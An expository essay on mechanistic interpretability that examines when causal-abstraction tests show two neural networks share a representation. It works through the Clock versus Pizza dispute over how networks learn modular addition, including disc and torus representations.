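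Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that the *vehicle* of a representation, the physical pattern that carries it, moved between the models, but makes no claim about the representation's content. The result is even weaker by the causal-role criterion, because a state that plays the role of "the square of 9" should lead to 81, and the study tested transfer in only one direction. The failures are also hard to interpret, because Mistral might have responded to an activation inserted at a different layer or at several positions.

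### Many explanations for one network

A causal-role criterion requires a description of the role. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether causal tests pick out only one description. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network is small enough for a computer to check a huge number of possible explanations.

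"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" tests the two usual ways of explaining a network, using networks that compute XOR. The first starts with an algorithm and searches for its variables in the network. With only two algorithms tried, this search found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. The second starts with circuits that can compute XOR on their own and looks for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate. It found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, more than 45,000 in all. Most of these explanations are incompatible, because they describe different steps or put the same step in different places.

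As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 8 to 3,700 with the first method and from 38 to 910,000 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

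These results weaken claims about what a state is more than claims that two networks share it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that an abstraction of a network carries over to any version of the network produced by an invertible translation. If two networks' states match exactly under such a translation, every explanation that fits one will fit the other, including explanations that are incompatible with each other. We could then say that the networks share a state without knowing whether to call it "OR" or "AND". But a researcher who looks for the "OR" state separately in each network may choose two states that don't correspond.

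### Maps that do the computing

A more serious problem arises when the translation can be complicated. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes two algorithms for comparing pairs. The first stores whether the left pair matches (L) and whether the right pair matches (R), and its last step compares L with R. The second stores L and the final answer (C), and its last step copies C.

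| L | R | C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

Once we know L, we can work out C from R or R from C, so the map from (L, R) to (L, C) is invertible. Through this map, a network that uses the first algorithm passes every interchange test for the second. To change C but not L, the researcher changes R, and the answer changes as the second algorithm predicts. To change L but not C, the researcher changes both L and R, and the answer stays the same, again as predicted. But the network hasn't computed the answer at this stage, and the map computes the last step instead. No affine map could do this, because whether L and R are equal is not an affine function of L and R.

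Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the problem is general. If there is no limit on the map, *any* algorithm for a task is an abstraction of *any* network that solves it, provided that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can;
- every layer gives each input a different activation;
- every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output;
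- the network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's steps in order.

Roughly, the map can decode the input from its activation, run the algorithm itself and return an activation that makes the network give the required output. The theorem covers only interventions that use values produced by real inputs, but those are the ones researchers perform.

In experiments, ordinary training can find such maps. On the task of comparing pairs, a flexible nonlinear map gave an IIA above 80% for networks with random weights. Sutter and colleagues also used a task in which a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi "gave it to", and should continue with "Juana". The algorithm for this task has one variable for the order of the names. With nonlinear maps, the algorithm reached a perfect IIA on randomly weighted Pythia models of every size. It could also be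 made to fit the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task. By this test, an untrained network would share a concept with a trained one.

Early philosophical accounts of computation held that a physical system performs a computation if some mapping takes its states to those of the computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard recall that "triviality arguments" persuaded many that this condition was far too easy to meet. Stich's method has the same weakness, because he lets the mapping from brain states to formulas vary from person to person and sets no limit on its complexity.

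### Simple maps, new inputs and minimality

The usual reply is to restrict the maps. DAS and MAS use rotations, and *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) also allows only linear maps. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, linear maps came close to a perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and their success during training roughly followed the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive, but they point out that restricting the maps to linear ones assumes networks encode information linearly, which is part of what researchers use such tests to find out.

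Linear maps don't always show which algorithm a network uses. In the Same-Object task, rotations fitted neither counting program well. When Grant and colleagues allowed any invertible linear map and a shift, the variables of both programs reached an IIA above 95%. They suggest that a linear map can build one program's variable from the other's, because Count is Demo Count minus Resp Count. A rotation has less freedom because it must keep the variables at right angles. Even with the looser maps, a third program reached only 72% on Multi-Object networks and 89% on Same-Object ones.

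A network with random weights is a useful control even when the alignment map is restricted to a rotation. Geiger and colleagues found that distributed alignment search (DAS) could not raise the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of a small random network above chance, but could when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. A wide layer contains so many random directions that some will have the desired effect. An IIA score from a large language model therefore means little without the score from an untrained model of the same width.

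Testing on new inputs addresses the theorem more directly, since a map that memorises inputs cannot handle ones it has not seen. When Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear map on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. The new inputs must differ in kind from the training inputs, because the maps that worked on random networks had also passed a test on unseen examples drawn from the same pool of names. Geiger, Harding and Icard likewise argue that generalisation and prediction are the best way to approach questions about which maps to allow. For two networks that count, a demanding test would train the map on swaps of numbers up to 10 and test it on larger ones.

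Another reply is to prefer the simplest explanation that passes. This helps rule out explanations that include useless neurons, but Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their networks. They also ask whether it would be right to dismiss a completely different algorithm because it needs one more node. They suggest stricter tests, which would require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Alternatively, researchers could accept several explanations as long as each lets them predict and control what the network does. That is reasonable for an engineer who wants to change a network's behaviour, but it leaves open which concept the network has.

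A single average can also hide where a match fails. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) instead proposes finding the sets of inputs within which every swap works. This could show that two networks share a number concept for small totals but not for large ones, which is more informative than an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 70%.

### How close this comes to fat syntax

Fat syntax covers a state's causal links with stimuli, behaviour and other internal states. An interchange intervention tests the links with stimuli and behaviour together, because the source input sets the state's value and the output shows its effect. It tests the links with other internal states only to the extent that they affect the output.

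Two neurons can pass this test and still differ in fat syntax, as in the two bird classifiers. The chain network takes in the four facts (feathers, beak, wings, hatching) one by one, while the branching network pairs them. Each has a neuron for "feathers and beak". If we swap that neuron's value between the networks, for any of the 16 source inputs and 16 target inputs, the output is always what the other network would have given after the same change. The two neurons therefore pass the test in both directions. Their fat syntax differs because only the chain network's neuron affects another hidden neuron.

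Swapping the other pair of hidden neurons shows the difference. A butterfly turns on the branching network's neuron for "wings and hatched". If we put that value into the chain network's second hidden neuron while it classifies a snake, the network answers "bird", because the snake hatched from an egg and the network treats the other three conditions as met. Putting the same value into the branching network does not change its answer for the snake, because its neuron for feathers and beak is still off.

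A researcher could also find the difference by changing the first neuron in each network and recording the other hidden neuron, which the full definition of causal abstraction allows. The usual IIA does not include that measurement. It scores behaviour, but under more conditions than an ordinary behavioural test, because the researcher varies the network's internal states as well as its inputs. It can separate networks that agree on every ordinary input, but how many it separates depends on which states the researcher chooses to swap.

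## Modular addition: one behaviour and a dispute over how many algorithms

Researchers have studied the internals of networks trained on modular addition in enough detail that we can try several criteria on the same networks. The task is to add a and b and give the remainder after dividing by n, as on a 12-hour clock, where a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1. There are only n² possible inputs (3,481 if n is 59), so a researcher can check whether two networks agree on all of them. Many trained networks do, but researchers disagree about whether they all use the same algorithm.

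### Adding angles and adding vectors

Networks trained on this task usually learn to place the numbers around a circle, a pattern that *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls robust across studies. The embedding of a includes the pair (cos A, sin A), where A = 2πfa/n and the whole number f is the circle's frequency. The embedding of b includes a similar pair with the angle B. With n = 12 and f = 1, the circle is a clock face with 30 degrees between neighbouring numbers. Most networks have several circles with different frequencies, which arrange the numbers in different orders.

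*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) distinguished two ways to compute the answer from the embeddings. The *Clock* adds the angles. For 3 and 4, that gives 90° + 120° = 210°, the position of 7. Adding angles requires multiplication, since cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. The *Pizza* adds the two embedding vectors, which requires no multiplication. Their sum lies on the line halfway between the two angles and gets shorter as the numbers get further apart on the circle.

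| Inputs | Answer | Clock points to | Vector sum points to | Length of vector sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 7 | 7 | 3.5 | 1.93 |
| 2 and 5 | 7 | 7 | 3.5 | 1.41 |
| 9 and 10 | 7 | 7 | 9.5 | 1.93 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | 8 | nowhere | 0 |

On a clock face, the vector sum for 3 and 4 points to 3.5, and the sum for 9 and 10 points in the opposite direction, to 9.5, although the answer is 7 in both cases. The later layers therefore have to give the same output for opposite directions, which they can do by doubling the angle. Twice 3.5 is 7, and twice 9.5 is 19, which is also 7 on the clock.

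ReLU neurons can approximately double an angle because they can compute absolute values (|x| is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)). For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and replacing t with t − 45° in that formula gives a value close to sin 2t. The two vector sums point at 105° and 285°, and for both angles the formulas give −0.71 and −0.37, the coordinates of a point at about 207°. The nearest number on the clock face is 7, at 210°.

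Trained networks use many neurons for this step. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that each neuron responds most strongly to one angle and raises the score of the number at twice that angle. A neuron tuned to 105° and one tuned to 285° therefore both raise the score of 7. The neurons' angles are spread almost evenly around the circle, so their errors largely cancel. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found the same doubling and even spread in simpler networks without attention.

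The Pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their vectors cancel out. On a clock face, the vector sum is zero both for 1 and 7 and for 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. If n is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but with n = 59 the sum can still be less than 3% of its maximum length. Using several circles helps, because numbers nearly opposite on one may be close together on another. Zhong and colleagues also found extra circles with twice the frequency of the main ones. On such a circle, 1 and 7 both lie at 60°, and the direction opposite their sum is 240°, the position of 8 on the original clock face.

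### From one algorithm to two

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) first described the Clock in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, using a small transformer that had learned addition with n = 113. The network used five frequencies, and for each one they could read cos(A + B) and sin(A + B) from the outputs of its feed-forward neurons. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's scores made its predictions much worse, while removing all the others made them better. They concluded that the network uses trigonometric identities to add the angles.

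This is strong evidence about what the network has computed by the end of its feed-forward layer, but weaker evidence about how it did so, because a Pizza network also has cos(A + B) and sin(A + B) at that point, multiplied by a factor that depends on the distance between the inputs.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the algorithm to other groups, which are sets of operations that can be combined, such as the ways to shuffle five cards. In their account, a network represents each operation by a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and compares the product with every possible answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and multiplying them adds the angles. Networks of two designs fitted this account on all seven groups the researchers tested, but networks with different random starting weights learned different sets of matrices. The researchers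 call this weak universality, meaning that the networks' circuits come from the same family. Under strong universality, every network would learn the same circuits.

They also found that a small part of an activation can be the most important. With n = 113, the product of the two matrices accounted for only 12% to 17% of the variation in the feed-forward neurons, but removing it ruined the networks' predictions. Similarity measures that give most weight to the directions with the most variation could easily miss it.

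Zhong and colleagues then compared two transformers with n = 59. One had ordinary learned attention. The other had constant attention, which gives both inputs the same weight whatever they are. They used two measures to tell the algorithms apart:

- *Gradient symmetricity* compares how the score of a possible answer responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. It is the average cosine between the two gradients. A Pizza should score 1, because only the sum of the embeddings matters. A Clock should score lower, because it multiplies them.
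- *Distance irrelevance* is the average spread of the correct answer's score among inputs with the same difference a − b, divided by its spread over all inputs. In an ideal Pizza, the correct answer's score on one circle is |cos((A − B)/2)|, which depends only on the difference, so the measure is 0. A high value suggests a Clock.

| | Constant attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
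| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Verdict | Pizza | Clock |

They also kept only one circle in each network's embeddings. Accuracy then fell to zero for certain differences between a and b in networks with constant attention, as expected from the Pizza algorithm, but did not depend on the difference in networks with learned attention. As the mix of constant and learned attention varied, networks switched fairly sharply from one pattern to the other, and some seemed to use both algorithms at once. Many networks fitted neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that mastered the task had circular embeddings by a strict test, and some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves.

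A network that adds the two embeddings before doing anything else must score 1 on gradient symmetricity whatever it learns, so the score of 0.99 mostly reflects the constant-attention design. Distance irrelevance and the one-circle test are better evidence, because a network with constant attention could in principle learn to correct for the length of the vector sum.

### A template based on remainders

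McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all these networks follow a single, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which says that if you have several divisors, no two of which share a factor greater than 1, then any whole number smaller than their product can be identified by its remainders. For example, 7 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 4. A sum on the clock face can therefore be found by working out its remainders for 3 and 4, then finding the number that has both.

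This doesn't work directly for 59, which is prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use sets of numbers that are close together on a circle instead of sets with exactly the same remainder. With n = 59 and f = 17, numbers 7 apart are neighbours on the circle, so 6, 13, 20, 27 and 34 form one such set, which they call an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a neighbourhood. Neighbours at one frequency are usually far apart at another, so a few frequencies together identify one number. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed for a clear answer grows only logarithmically with n. The number in trained networks followed a logarithmic curve closely, except in networks with a single hidden layer and no learned embeddings, which use every frequency.

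Their theory assumes *simple neurons*. Before the ReLU, the weighted sum z of a simple neuron is

z = cos(A + φ) + cos(B + ψ),

where φ and ψ are fixed angles called phases. This formula fitted the first hidden layer well in networks with constant attention, learned attention or no attention. Nanda and colleagues had described the neurons with products of sines and cosines, but they were describing the neurons' outputs. A ReLU applied to a sum of two cosines produces such products, so the two descriptions are compatible.

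McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a standard method for searching a graph, which a programmer can implement with different data structures. They say that Pizza and Clock circuits could both implement their algorithm, and they do not claim that the networks are identical in detail. So at this stage, Zhong and colleagues could accept the algorithm as a shared template and still maintain that two different algorithms implement it.

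### The disc and the torus

Several of the same researchers make a stronger claim in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They downloaded a Pizza model and a Clock model that Zhong and colleagues had published. For each model, they took all the first-layer neurons with one frequency and applied principal component analysis to their weighted sums. In both models, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation and the points formed the disc that vector addition produces, so the supposed Clock looked like a Pizza.

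They also trained 703 networks of each of four designs:

| Design | How it combines the embeddings | Shape in the first hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| MLP-Add | adds them | disc |
| Constant attention | adds them with equal weights | disc |
| Learned attention | adds them with weights that depend on the inputs | mostly disc |
| MLP-Concat | places them side by side | torus |

A torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, keeps a and b separate because each point on it combines a position on one circle with a position on another. The disc contains only the vector sum of the two positions.

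Their theorem explains why these two shapes occur. Expanding the formula for a simple neuron gives

z = cos A cos φ − sin A sin φ + cos B cos ψ − sin B sin ψ.

If φ = ψ in every neuron, this becomes

z = (cos A + cos B) cos φ − (sin A + sin B) sin φ.

Every neuron is then a mixture of the vector sum's two coordinates, and the activations form a disc. If the two phases vary independently, the neurons depend on cos A, sin A, cos B and sin B separately, and the activations form a torus.

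The theorem assumes that all the neurons are simple, that the phases are spread over a continuous range, and that the two phases have the same distribution, which is natural because a + b = b + a. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues add that a Clock cannot occur under these assumptions.

The first assumption alone rules out a Clock. A simple neuron adds a number that depends only on a to a number that depends only on b, so its values for (0, 0) and (6, 6) must have the same total as its values for (0, 6) and (6, 0). With n = 12, the Clock's first coordinate, cos(A + B), is 1 for each of the first two inputs and −1 for each of the other two. The totals are therefore 2 and −2, which no mixture of simple neurons can produce.

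So the theorem rules out the Clock only in the first hidden layer, and only if the neurons there are simple. Only experiments can establish whether they are. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that training a network with one hidden neuron need not produce a single frequency. That network is much narrower than the ones in this dispute, but the result confirms that training does not guarantee the simple neurons researchers observe.

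### Does the Clock occur in trained networks?

The phases are the best evidence that it does not. For each neuron, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the input pair (a, b) that activated it most. If the phases are equal, this pair has a = b. Most neurons in the networks that add embeddings or use attention were on or near the line a = b, while those in MLP-Concat were spread widely. On a measure of distance between distributions, the two attention designs were about 0.03 apart, and each was at least 0.17 from MLP-Concat.

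They can also explain why Zhong and colleagues' measures seemed to reveal a Clock. When they applied these measures to all four designs, MLP-Add was at one extreme and MLP-Concat at the other. Since MLP-Concat has a torus rather than a Clock, high distance irrelevance is not specific to Clocks. The measures seem to reflect how far apart a neuron's two phases are. Another reason for caution is Yip and colleagues' finding that the extra circles with doubled frequencies make the scores of constant-attention networks look more like those of a Clock.

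Zhong and colleagues could reply that they defined the Pizza by the pattern of its output scores rather than by its internal circuit, and that finding a disc in the first layer does not change that pattern. The two attention designs also differ on Zhong and colleagues' measures. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe the difference as small, but their own table gives a distance of 0.78 for gradient symmetricity and labels it "very strong". Part of that difference comes from the design, as explained above, but it still means that learned attention does something constant attention cannot.

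A more serious reply concerns the 1% of variation that the disc leaves out. If the learned-attention network had only a disc, it should do badly on near-opposite inputs when limited to one circle, as the constant-attention network did. Zhong and colleagues found that it did not. Something else must carry the information, and Chughtai and colleagues' results suggest that a small component might be enough. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues themselves report a possible source. In networks with learned attention, a few first-layer neurons also contain a term that depends on a + b, as a Clock's neurons would. They describe attention as a nonlinearity too weak to give every neuron such a term.

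A direct test would be to remove everything but the disc from the first hidden layer of a learned-attention network, one frequency at a time, and see whether the network still handles near-opposite inputs. If it does, the Clock-like part is irrelevant to its behaviour. If it fails only on those inputs, the network is a hybrid. Until someone runs this test, the evidence suggests that first layers made up entirely of Clock neurons do not occur in the networks studied so far, but some networks may depend on a small Clock-like component.

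Later experiments do not settle this either. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with many learning rules on addition with n = 31. Every network that generalised used circles and frequencies, and none used the Pizza. But their networks receive the two inputs side by side, as MLP-Concat does, so the likely alternative to the Pizza is a torus rather than a Clock.

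Large language models may not use a circle that matches the task's period, such as 12 for months or 24 for hours. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a Llama model answers questions about hours and months with ordinary base-10 addition. Asked what time it is four hours after 18:00, it computes 18 + 4 = 22 on several circles, on which the numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps. The same neurons respond in the same pattern to seven hours after 06:00 and seven months after June, both of which are 6 + 7.

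### How finely to divide algorithms

Even complete agreement about the activations would not determine how many algorithms there are. Suppose that the networks with attention really do have only a disc in their first hidden layer. Whether two networks share an algorithm would then still depend on the description:

| What has to match | Constant and learned attention | Disc and torus |
|---|---|---|
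| Outputs for all inputs | same | same |
| Template based on approximate cosets | same | same |
| Rule that links a neuron's phases to its output | same | same |
| Shape of the first-layer activations | same | different |
| Whether attention weights depend on the inputs | different | not comparable, since MLP-Concat has no attention |

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues propose that networks of all four designs compute the same map, from a torus formed by the two circular embeddings to a circle formed by the answers, and differ only in their intermediate steps. This is true, but it also holds for any other network that has circular embeddings and gives the right answers on a circle, including an ideal Clock. If computing this map is enough to make two algorithms the same, then the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm, and we can conclude this without examining the first hidden layer.

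The rule for phases is a better basis for unification. In a disc network, a neuron with phase φ for both inputs has output phase 2φ, which is how the network doubles the angle. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network with independent input phases φ and ψ and output phase φ + ψ for each neuron also solves the task, with a probability that approaches 1 as the network gets wider. The disc is the special case in which φ = ψ. One formula therefore covers both shapes, and unlike the map from torus to circle, it rules out some networks that give the right answers, including an ideal Clock.

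One argument for counting the disc and the torus as two algorithms is that the disc discards information. The inputs (3, 4) and (4, 3) share a point in the disc but not on the torus, and with n = 12 the disc also merges (1, 7) with (2, 8), which have different answers. A linear map turns the torus into the disc by adding the two circles' coordinates, but no map can turn the disc back into the torus. They are therefore different under a criterion that allows only invertible affine maps. The networks also behave differently internally, since near-opposite inputs produce a weak signal in a disc network and a normal one in a torus network.

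The same issue arises at a finer level with attention. Networks with learned attention calculate attention weights from the inputs, while networks with constant attention do not. The two designs therefore differ in skinny syntax if those weights count as internal states, even when both produce the same disc, but they may not differ if only the activations of the first hidden layer count.

Two networks can use the same algorithm and still respond differently to damage and further training. Sager and colleagues use "algorithm" for the procedure and "circuit" for the way the neurons carry it out. By changing only how the learning signal was shared among neurons, they obtained networks with the same algorithm but circuits of very different sizes. One kind effectively used about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer, and the other about 254. The larger circuits withstood random deletion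 of neurons better, while the smaller ones learned subtraction about twice as fast. Predicting these effects therefore requires knowing the size of a network's circuit as well as its algorithm.
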